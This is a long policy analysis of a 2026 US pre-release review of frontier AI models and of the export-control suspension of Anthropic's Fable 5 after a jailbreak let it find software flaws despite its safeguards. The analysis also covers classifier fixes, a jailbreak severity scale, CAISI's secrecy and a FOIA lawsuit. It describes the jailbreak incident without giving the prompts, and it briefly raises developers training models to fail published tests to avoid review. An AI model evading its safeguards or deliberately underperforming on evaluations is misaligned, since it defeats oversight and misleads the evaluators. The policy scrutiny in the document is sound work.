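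The administration justifies excluding open models by arguing that they lower costs, support research and let organisations use AI without sending sensitive data to another company. On the day officials told developers about the exclusion, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said at a security conference that he wanted American open-source AI to become the world's preferred choice. A voluntary American review would also miss many of the strongest open models, because Chinese companies make them. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework was never the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen. This is a fair point about Chinese developers, but it doesn't justify letting an American company skip the review by publishing its model's weights.

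American developers of closed models can also decline the review. Just Security regards this as the order's main flaw, because the developer most in need of a check may be the one that refuses. Cairncross defends the voluntary approach, arguing that formal regulation would strangle the industry and be obsolete within 48 hours. He prefers a flexible arrangement in which companies and officials exchange information and respond quickly. Flexibility is useful when the tests need constant revision, but it does not require letting developers opt out. Congress could make testing compulsory and let the agencies choose the tests.

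Companies may rarely refuse the review. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the review is voluntary "in name only" because companies have seen what the government did to Anthropic. If he is right, the review covers more closed models than the order's text suggests. But its coverage depends on how much companies fear the administration, and they may fear it less under another president.

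The Congressional Research Service also questions whether the review is long enough to find the risks. Thirty days is plenty for an automated benchmark, since testers can run many copies of a model at once, but it is a much tighter limit for specialists who need to learn how the model behaves, build a realistic network for it to attack and read through what it did. President Biden's 2024 memorandum also gave the NNSA 30 days for a nuclear evaluation, but they began when the agency received the model. In the current review, a developer can use up part of the time arguing over terms, or offer fewer than 30 days.

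Defenders also need time, and it has to come from the partner phase. If a model finds thousands of flaws, software companies must confirm each one, write a fix and persuade customers to install it. Restoring the May draft's 90 days would have given the government longer to test, but it still would not have guaranteed the partners any time. One commentator, who collected Sacks's remarks, thought the shorter limit was probably right for a voluntary scheme, because 90 days is longer than a whole product cycle.

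The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, when Lawfare, a publication on national security law, ran Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Conner asked which models the framework covers, who is allowed to see it, and whether it stops developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. The last question matters most to Britain, because the order gives the American government access ahead of "other trusted partners", and the AI Security Institute might have to wait or might not qualify as a partner at all. Neither the White House nor the British government would tell Axios whether foreign governments could be partners, according to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The institute did test a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its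 release in November, so any ban on sharing either has exceptions or did not apply to that model.

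## How undisclosed findings restricted the release of models

Officials first forced AI models off the market before they had built the NSA's secret test. On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed the order for a voluntary review, the Commerce Department restricted two new Anthropic models over a security finding it did not publish. Anthropic shut them down for everyone that night. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of its new model at the government's request.

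### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added classifiers to block requests for help with hacking. It set them strictly so that fewer harmful requests would get through, knowing they would also block many harmless ones.

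Before the launch, the US government, the British AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and that the government did not object. Anthropic later said it had received explicit approval.

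Officials already had doubts about who was using Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relays a Washington Post account of how these doubts arose. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them foreign, for access to an earlier Mythos model. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic cut off one telecoms company at the government's request. Even so, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

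Meanwhile, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way of prompting Fable that got it to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the finding during a White House call about something else, and officials encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading developers' models. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

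Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable. According to an Anthropic source, they called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for more time and information but did not promise to withdraw anything.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to let any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, use either model anywhere in the world. It faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for all customers.

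### What officials feared and what Anthropic saw

Lutnick wrote that there was an unacceptable risk of military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern getting the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. His wording closely follows the regulation he was using. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said more bluntly in public that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable.

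Officials had reason to worry about the abilities that Fable's safeguards blocked. Defense One (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him Mythos needed only hours to get into "almost all of our classified systems". A jailbreak that exposed abilities like that would have made them available to anyone with a Fable account. The main dispute is over how much this jailbreak exposed.

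Government officials checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had "proof", according to Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). It is unclear what they thought the NSA had proved. The agency may have confirmed only that the technique got past a safeguard, which Anthropic accepts, or it may have found that the technique unlocked dangerous abilities, which Anthropic denies.

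In its statement that night, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, one that unblocks a specific behaviour and little else. The company had also read a report that it believed was the basis for the letter. It said the flaws listed in the report were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

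Anthropic gave a fuller account on 30 June. In one case, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement had not mentioned. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic names eight, including its own small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

If these results are right, the demonstrated uplift was close to zero, because a person blocked from using Fable could get the same help elsewhere. The result for Kimi is especially awkward for the government, since an American export control cannot stop Chinese intelligence from using a Chinese model.

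Testing the jailbreak on flaws that a small model can find does not show what it would have allowed on harder ones. Testers would have to use the same technique on software with flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its published comparisons cover only the flaws in Amazon's report. The NSA could have run the harder test, but outsiders do not know whether it did.

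Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the contents, because the researchers had asked questions that defenders normally ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. Unless the signatories had also read the report, their letter is better evidence of what the industry thought about the restrictions than of how serious the jailbreak was.

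### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again and restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter did not cover Fable, so Mythos 5 came back first despite its weaker safeguards. This order makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who could use the models, since they could vet a short list of organisations but not the public.

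For Fable, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic says the answers in the remaining cases may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. But the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

When Fable blocks a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers the user instead. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 is one of the models that could find the same flaws, so the fix may do little to limit what the user learns. But it does keep people from using the technique to reach Fable's stronger abilities.

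Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the restrictions. If this judgment did cover the old safeguards, Lutnick's own testers disagreed with the view that the original Fable was too weakly protected to sell. However, CAISI's opinion is public only through Anthropic, and strong safeguards can still have a serious flaw.

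Lutnick lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic had promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. It did not define what would count as either, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by a law firm that represented a customer suing over the restrictions.

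Anthropic has committed to giving the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will also supply computing power for government tests and assign staff to work with the testers.

The company is also drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the last, because the prompting was simple. The June dispute may have been partly about which of these criteria matters most. Officials may have focused on how easily the technique could spread, and Anthropic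 on how little new capability it gave users.

### GPT-5.6 and the rejected models

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned. The company had planned to open the model to everyone, but Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the government had asked for a limited preview. He called the change "bad news". OpenAI said publicly that it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default.

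The accounts differ on how much control the government had. O'Brien (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that only customers approved by the administration could use the model. OpenAI's announcement described partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean only that OpenAI sent officials a list. If officials could remove names from that list, they were deciding which customers could use the model.

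On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. Public accounts describe a cybersecurity review but no specific flaw in GPT-5.6, so outsiders cannot tell whether the government found a problem that OpenAI fixed, found nothing, or only wanted time to protect its own systems.

Later that month, CNBC's sources said the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models early, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Both accounts could be true if officials decide who gets early access and companies decide when to release the models generally. The denial is harder to reconcile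 with the green light for GPT-5.6.

In a December article mainly about the government's request for a pause in some cryptography research, VandeHei reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". He may have been counting Fable 5 and Mythos 5 among those pulled back. But he also wrote that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models, and "rejected" suggests that some never came out.

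If agency findings have also stopped models before release, the public knows much less about those models than about Fable. Fable's customers noticed within hours when it disappeared. Anthropic had to explain why, reporters obtained the letter, and outside experts could argue about the evidence. A company that drops an unreleased model doesn't have to explain the decision to customers, and it may prefer not to disclose that a security agency thought the model was dangerous.

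### Export control letters

The Commerce Department restricted Fable with an "is-informed" letter, which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell an individual company that it needs a licence for exports it could previously make without one. The requirement takes effect immediately, with no public consultation. The government has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The government does not publish the letters, and the public could read the one sent to Anthropic only because Bloomberg published a copy four days later.

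Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is the regulation on military intelligence, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching the military intelligence services of certain countries. BIS presumes it will refuse applications for these licences.

The other ground is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, including by informing a single company. But the controls are for technologies that the government has identified through a process that includes public comment, according to the text on govinfo, the government's publications site. On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process and, if not, what allowed him to skip it.

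Lawyers also doubted that the regulation could support a worldwide ban. The regulation names a few countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreign national. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he did not explain which military intelligence purposes the models would serve.

A more basic question is whether using a chatbot counts as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. A foreign employee who handles a model's weights probably receives technology in this sense, but a customer who uses the chatbot never sees the weights.

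In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

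The government could reply that a foreign company can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers, so access may leak part of the technology. Rozenshtein, a law professor who thought the government's authority plausible, suggests another argument in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), that an answer which helps someone build a hacking tool might itself be controlled technology. But this theory would justify blocking particular answers more easily than blocking all foreign use, unless the government could show that Anthropic's filters did not work. The legal question therefore depends on the unpublished finding.

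### Appeals and lawsuits

A company that receives a letter can appeal within the department. BIS's *Part 756* gives it 45 days to write to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security with a precise statement of why the action should be reversed. The Under Secretary may refuse a hearing and need only decide within "a reasonable time". The decision is final but must be written and include reasons. The restriction stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary agrees to suspend it.

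This appeal would have done little for Anthropic. Lutnick had signed the letter, so the company would have been asking one of his subordinates to overrule him. It would also have had to explain precisely why the decision was wrong, even though the letter gave no specific details of the concern. The deadline for filing was 27 July, nearly four weeks after the models came back.

The courts offer companies limited help. Title 50 of the U.S. Code (*War and National Defense*) exempts most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies usually use to challenge an agency's decision as arbitrary. A company can still argue that officials exceeded the powers Congress gave them or violated the Constitution. If the decision relied on classified information, the government may show that information to the judge but not to the company.

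Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. It is an American company with employees in Canada, and it had built its platform on Fable. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The case ended without a ruling on whether the letter was lawful, so the department can send another on the same grounds.

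### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress calls the result a de facto licensing system, in which the administration sets the standards for powerful models, picks their first users and decides when companies may release them. It describes the restrictions on Anthropic as a "stark contradiction" of the June order's clause against mandatory licensing. That claim is too strong legally, because the clause does not cover the export control law that Lutnick used, though a company that had read the clause as general protection would still have been badly misled.

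In an ordinary licensing system, a company needs permission before it sells, under rules that also bind its competitors. The letter to Anthropic required a licence, but it came after the release and applied to one company. OpenAI received no such letter and chose to comply with a request. The two events look more like licensing when considered together, because OpenAI agreed to its limited preview two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

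Officials' own remarks also support the critics. One told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration, so that the government could first make sure its own defences were strong enough. That amounts to a permission requirement, though no written rule imposed one. Others complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the June order, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), which suggests that they expected the company to take part in the voluntary programme.

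This arrangement gave developers less security than a formal licence, which normally sets conditions for its withdrawal. Anthropic says the government approved Fable, but the company had to take the model down three days after the launch. Anthropic may be overstating the approval, but without a written decision nobody can check what officials agreed to.

The argument for acting quickly is that a jailbreak can spread online in an afternoon, while an agency may need weeks to judge how serious it is. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by an export lawyer, calls the government's case persuasive on these grounds. Officials could stop the export first and settle the technical merits later, since Anthropic could switch Fable back on but nobody could undo an attack on a bank. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports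 that senior officials described the controls as a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate.

The argument is good for the first day of the suspension but weaker for the eighteenth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a day without Fable costs its users $20 million and a serious attack would cost $10 billion. A day's suspension is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of an attack by more than 1 in 500. Officials who had just heard from Amazon and the NSA could reasonably have thought it did. Once testers had shown that other models could do everything in the report, the benefit of another day depended on whether the jailbreak allowed anything beyond what the report described. Officials should have been trying to find that out.

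The suspension also had drawbacks for security. Defenders lost a tool for finding flaws, and Defense One reported that the controls could disrupt some of the NSA's own work with Mythos. Rozenshtein adds that a ban on foreign employees might keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

Few people in this dispute think the government should have no power to stop a dangerous model. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and suggests that Congress may need to give the president a clear power to restrict models temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Days before the letter, Amodei argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a model when outside assessment finds unacceptable risks. Both object to officials using such a power without published standards or a duty to show their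 evidence.

### Answering a finding without seeing it

Anthropic could answer the government as well as it did because the finding came from another company. It had heard from Amazon before the White House called, and had read what it believed was the right report. Its engineers could repeat the technique, train a classifier to block it and try the same tasks on other models. If NSA staff had discovered the jailbreak while attacking a copy of a classified network, Anthropic might have faced a 90-minute deadline with no information beyond a phone call.

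A developer that has not seen the agency's finding can still point to its general record, as Anthropic did when it cited the thousands of hours that testers had spent on Fable's safeguards. But a good record cannot disprove a specific claim that someone has bypassed the safeguards. The developer would have to search for the jailbreak on its own, and if it found and fixed one, it would not know whether that was the one the agency meant. Only the agency could confirm this, by repeating its test on the new version.

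Some claims would be hard to answer even with the full transcript. Anthropic's engineers can show that a flaw is easy to find, but not that Chinese military intelligence has no plans to use Fable. They could search the company's records for suspicious accounts, but this would be far easier if the government told them what to look for. They also cannot dispute a claim that the same technique works against a secret government system, because they do not know how the system is built.

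The government has a legitimate reason to limit what it writes down, since a leaked jailbreak would help the people it is worried about. But that is a weak reason to withhold the jailbreak from the developer, which has to know the technique to fix the problem. An agency could give the developer the prompts and the model's replies while keeping secret which network it had tested or which foreign group it was watching. The developer could then at least check whether the replies were dangerous and whether other models gave them too.

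When even the replies are classified, someone else would have to test the government's claim. Developers could send employees with clearances, if the agency agreed that they needed to know. A judge can read the evidence alone, but no engineer from the other side would be there to point out that a much smaller model could do the same thing. The four House members asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations and red-team reports behind his decision, and asked whether Anthropic had received the factual basis for it. They offered to hear the answers in a classified session, according to Rep. Liccardo's office's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They could then have compared the government's evidence with Anthropic's account without making the jailbreak public.

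## What is kept from the public, and the reasons given

The public rarely sees even as much of the evidence as Anthropic saw in June. In the NSA's review, the government withholds the test questions, the threshold, the results, the rules of the process and the names of the trusted partners who get a model early. Its reasons are good for some of these and poor for others.

| Withheld item | Formal basis for withholding it | Who can see it |
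|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Executive Order 14409 makes the benchmarking process classified | Officials with clearances |
| Threshold for a covered frontier model | Part of the classified process | The same officials, and developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| Results | The order leaves sharing to the agencies' judgement | Officials, and the developer in part |
| Rules of the process (the framework) | The order does not classify them, but the government now withholds them on national security grounds | Officials and the companies they briefed |
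| Names of trusted partners | National security and commercial confidentiality | Officials, and probably each developer for its own models |

Even the companies that officials briefed on the framework may not have the final text. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that people at the August meeting could not scan or photograph the document, so they now rely largely on memory.

### The halt to CAISI's publications

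In early June 2026, Trump administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it tested. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of them. The pause was meant to last while the government implemented Trump's 2 June order. CAISI could still test models and share its findings with other agencies.

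According to the Journal, the instruction came amid growing concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda. Rivalry may also have been a reason, since some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

Fear of misuse is a weaker reason to stop reporting on Chinese models that anyone can download and test than to say little about what the strongest American models can do. CAISI had recently published several reports on such Chinese models. In one, NIST (2025) found that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American models. CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and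 NIST reported only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model. The last report before the halt, in May 2026, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

Senator Ted Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, objected to the halt in CAISI's publishing in a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Kratsios (announced in Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He welcomed the NSA's involvement and did not ask to see its classified benchmark. He argued, however, that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek's security flaws helps American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".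 The White House could address most of his argument by letting CAISI report only on Chinese models.

On 23 July, CAISI and the British AI Security Institute released a joint assessment of Moonshot's model Kimi K3, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent and the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, points out that the American models are unnamed, so readers can't tell which American company had the model best at hacking.

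In August, Ro Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman from California, wrote to the Commerce Department to complain that results "are no longer being published". He seems to have meant research on how Chinese models manipulate their answers. CAISI's 2025 report covered this and found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. The Kimi K3 assessment, which Khanna's letter also quotes, covered only hacking.

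CAISI has also resumed public work on testing methods. In October, Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests, partnered with the centre to publish a benchmark for judging a model's risk in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). In November, the centre asked for public comments on a draft about measuring uplift, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). But it does not appear to have published a result for a named American model since the halt.

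### The Protect Democracy suit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, tried to get the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request federal records and sue if an agency refuses. On 7 August it sent its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) to Cairncross's office, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The group asked for the framework's text, the names of companies that were taking part or that officials had considered, and the legal authority for the review. It made the same three requests about GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the government set up under the June order.

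Protect Democracy had received no records when it sued on 1 September. Cairncross's office had replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), the group asked the court to make the agencies finish their searches by 15 September and, by the end of the month, either produce the records or justify withholding them.

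The government responded quickly at first, sending 132 pages by mid-September. Protect Democracy shared them with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who writes about AI. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the disclosure "very partly" revealed the framework and that almost nobody knew what was in it.

On 15 September the parties narrowed the request to four categories in a report filed with the court. Protect Democracy still wanted the framework's text, records of the legal authority for both programmes, and the terms of participation that the government had given AI companies for GOLD EAGLE. It dropped its request for the names of participating companies and asked instead for documents identifying the trusted partners.

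On 30 October the government refused to release anything in these categories. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it did so despite an agreement with the group in September. The fullest account of the reply is Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a website that follows AI lawsuits. The government listed 30 records, totalling 60 pages:

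| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 records, mostly emails to AI developers, identifying trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers national security secrets. Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 4 is for confidential business information, and Exemption 5 is for privileged government communications, such as legal advice and advice to the President.

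The national security claim is hard to reconcile with what the White House said in August. Exemption 1 applies only to properly classified information, but when Axios reported on the unpublished framework, a White House official implied that it was unclassified and said this did not mean the administration would "broadcast" it to everyone. Officials had also presented it to company staff, some of whom probably lacked clearances. The government may have classified the framework later, or the official may have been speaking imprecisely.

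Exemption 5 has a similar difficulty, because it protects communications within the government and officials had shown the framework to outsiders. They had also called the framework complete, which makes it harder to argue that it was advice towards a decision. The presidential communications privilege is broader and can cover final documents, so it may be the government's better argument.

The government also says that it cannot release even part of any record. This is hard to believe for the framework, because the June order already lists subjects that the framework should cover, including confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property. Releasing at least those headings should be harmless.

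In the index, the government cites the May draft order as its record of the legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE. If its search was thorough, officials may never have obtained a separate legal opinion on the finished framework. The index also lists no record described as the terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE.

The emails about trusted partners begin on 25 June, the day before OpenAI announced its limited preview of GPT-5.6. According to Bot Mutiny, they identify partners "cleared" for access to a model before its release, which supports critics who say officials choose the first users. The government says the names came from confidential customer lists it received for national security purposes. Developers may therefore be proposing the partners, with officials approving them.

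By 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions, so a judge might still order the government to release some of the records.

### The case for secrecy

A published result can show an attacker which model to use. Someone looking for help with a cyberattack has many models to choose from and could waste weeks on ones that refuse or give poor advice. A report that one model is unusually good at a certain kind of attack, or that one of its safeguards fails, would save that time. CAISI and the British institute took a small risk when they reported that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from trying to develop attacks, since anyone could have discovered this by asking the model. The risk would be far greater if an agency described an unfixed jailbreak in a closed model, or named the step in weapon design that a model gets right.

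Tests also lose their value when people can read them. Suppose a model can solve 20 per cent of hacking tasks, but 30 of the 100 tasks in a test have leaked into its training data with their solutions. It might solve all 30 of those and about 14 of the other 70, for a score of 44 per cent. In a test for danger, this error is on the side of caution because it makes the model look more capable than it is. But a developer that wanted to avoid the review could train its model to fail the published tasks while remaining good at similar ones. Keeping the questions secret makes both problems less likely.

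There is a similar argument for hiding the exact threshold. A developer that knew it could aim just below it. A foreign government might also infer from the threshold how capable an attacker the NSA thinks American networks can withstand.

Developers may tell the government more if they trust it to keep what they say private. Reviewers want to see unreleased models and ask about known weaknesses, and under a voluntary scheme a company can refuse. A company that expected its model's worst result to be made public might send a weaker version or none at all. This is a serious argument, but it does not require keeping everything secret. The British institute publishes many of its results and still gets some models early, though American companies have reportedly withheld others.

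Partner names may also need protection because organisations with early access to a model like Mythos are good targets for spies who want to steal that access. A full list would help a foreign intelligence service choose among them.

These arguments do little to justify keeping the rules of the process secret. A seven-page framework on who may use a model, and how to protect it in the meantime, need not describe any flaws or test questions. Some of the security precautions might help a thief, but the government could redact those. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to keep the framework private "baffling". Fortune (2026) could not establish whether the government did so for national security or to avoid comments from outside experts.

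### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can look for mistakes in the Kimi K3 assessment because it describes the tests. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack in one of ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 30 per cent would succeed at most once in about 15 per cent of ten-attempt tests, so Kimi K3 may be considerably more capable than this result suggests. The network also had no active defenders, which makes the test easier than a real attack. When the NSA tests a model in secret, only insiders can catch weaknesses like these, and the agency has hacking interests of its own.

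Secrecy also prevents other governments from learning from the review. Josh Becker, a California state senator, told the court in the Protect Democracy case that his legislature was considering standards for some of the same dangers but could not tell whether they would fit the federal rules, because "the Legislature cannot harmonize with what it cannot see". The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this secrecy with the European Union's practice of publishing the criteria for the risk categories in its AI Act.

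Businesses have the same problem. Griff Bohm invests in companies that check AI systems for safety and regulatory compliance. He told the court that investors can put a price on burdensome rules, but not on rules they cannot know. Tom Chavez, who founds and finances start-ups, argued that secrecy favours established companies because new ones are not at the meetings. Protect Democracy chose both witnesses, and both have money at stake. But Semafor also reported industry concern that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer their models because they knew too little about the review. If so, secrecy is reducing the number of models the government gets to test.

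Critics with different views on regulation have objected to the private framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook "doesn't work" if only tech companies know its contents, according to Fortune (2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, predicted a system "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than President Biden's.

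Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Arthur Rothrock, whose company Legion LegalTech sued over the suspension of Fable, told the court that about 100 organisations reportedly get models early. He could not find out whether his competitors were among them, or how to apply. A company that could build on a better model for several weeks before its rivals would have a commercial advantage.

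Protect Democracy fears that political considerations could decide who gets early access. Its records request cites a Wall Street Journal report that Trump takes a close interest in how much companies donate to his political causes. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, adds that the administration has retaliated against AI companies that set limits on how it could use their technology. The group offers no evidence that a donation bought anyone early access. An investigator looking for such evidence would need to know which organisations officials approved and which they turned down, then check whether donors did better than similar organisations that gave nothing. The government has refused to release the names of the approved organisations, and if a list of those turned down exists, it is not public.

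### What could be published

CAISI's earlier reports show that an agency can publish a useful finding without revealing its methods to attackers. The 94 per cent figure was enough to show businesses that DeepSeek's model was easy to jailbreak, and they did not need to see the malicious requests. The centre also wrote about how models cheat when tested on tasks they carry out on their own, a subject listed on NIST's *CAISI Research Blog*. No attack appears to have been traced to any of this work, although such a link would be hard to find.

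These reports are weaker evidence about closed American models. Attackers could download DeepSeek's models and repeat CAISI's tests, so the reports revealed little they could not discover themselves. For the Kimi K3 comparison, CAISI and the British institute tested American models with some of their safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer cannot do. A thief could learn from a detailed report on one of those models how valuable it would be to steal.

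The framework is the safest to publish of the items the government withholds. Officials have already shown it to several competing companies, and other developers need to read it to decide whether to take part. The government could remove any details about how it stores models and release the rest.

Officials could also describe the threshold without disclosing the exact cutoff. In the Kimi K3 assessment, the best American models achieved the most serious kind of attack in ExploitBench, running code of the attacker's choice, on an average of 20 of 41 tasks. Officials could announce that models at about that level are likely to need review, but still decide using secret tasks and a secret cutoff. Developers would then know roughly how close their models were to the cutoff, but would find it hard to train a model to score just below it.

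Publishing results requires more care. The NSA or CAISI could publish a short summary of cyber results for each named model once it is on general sale and the developer has fixed any flaws reviewers found. Companies might dislike being compared, but some already publish scores on hacking tests in their own reports. Nuclear results are more sensitive, even when summarised in a single sentence. If the NNSA announced every year that the latest models offered no meaningful help, and then one year made no announcement, a foreign weapons programme could guess that the newest model was worth trying.

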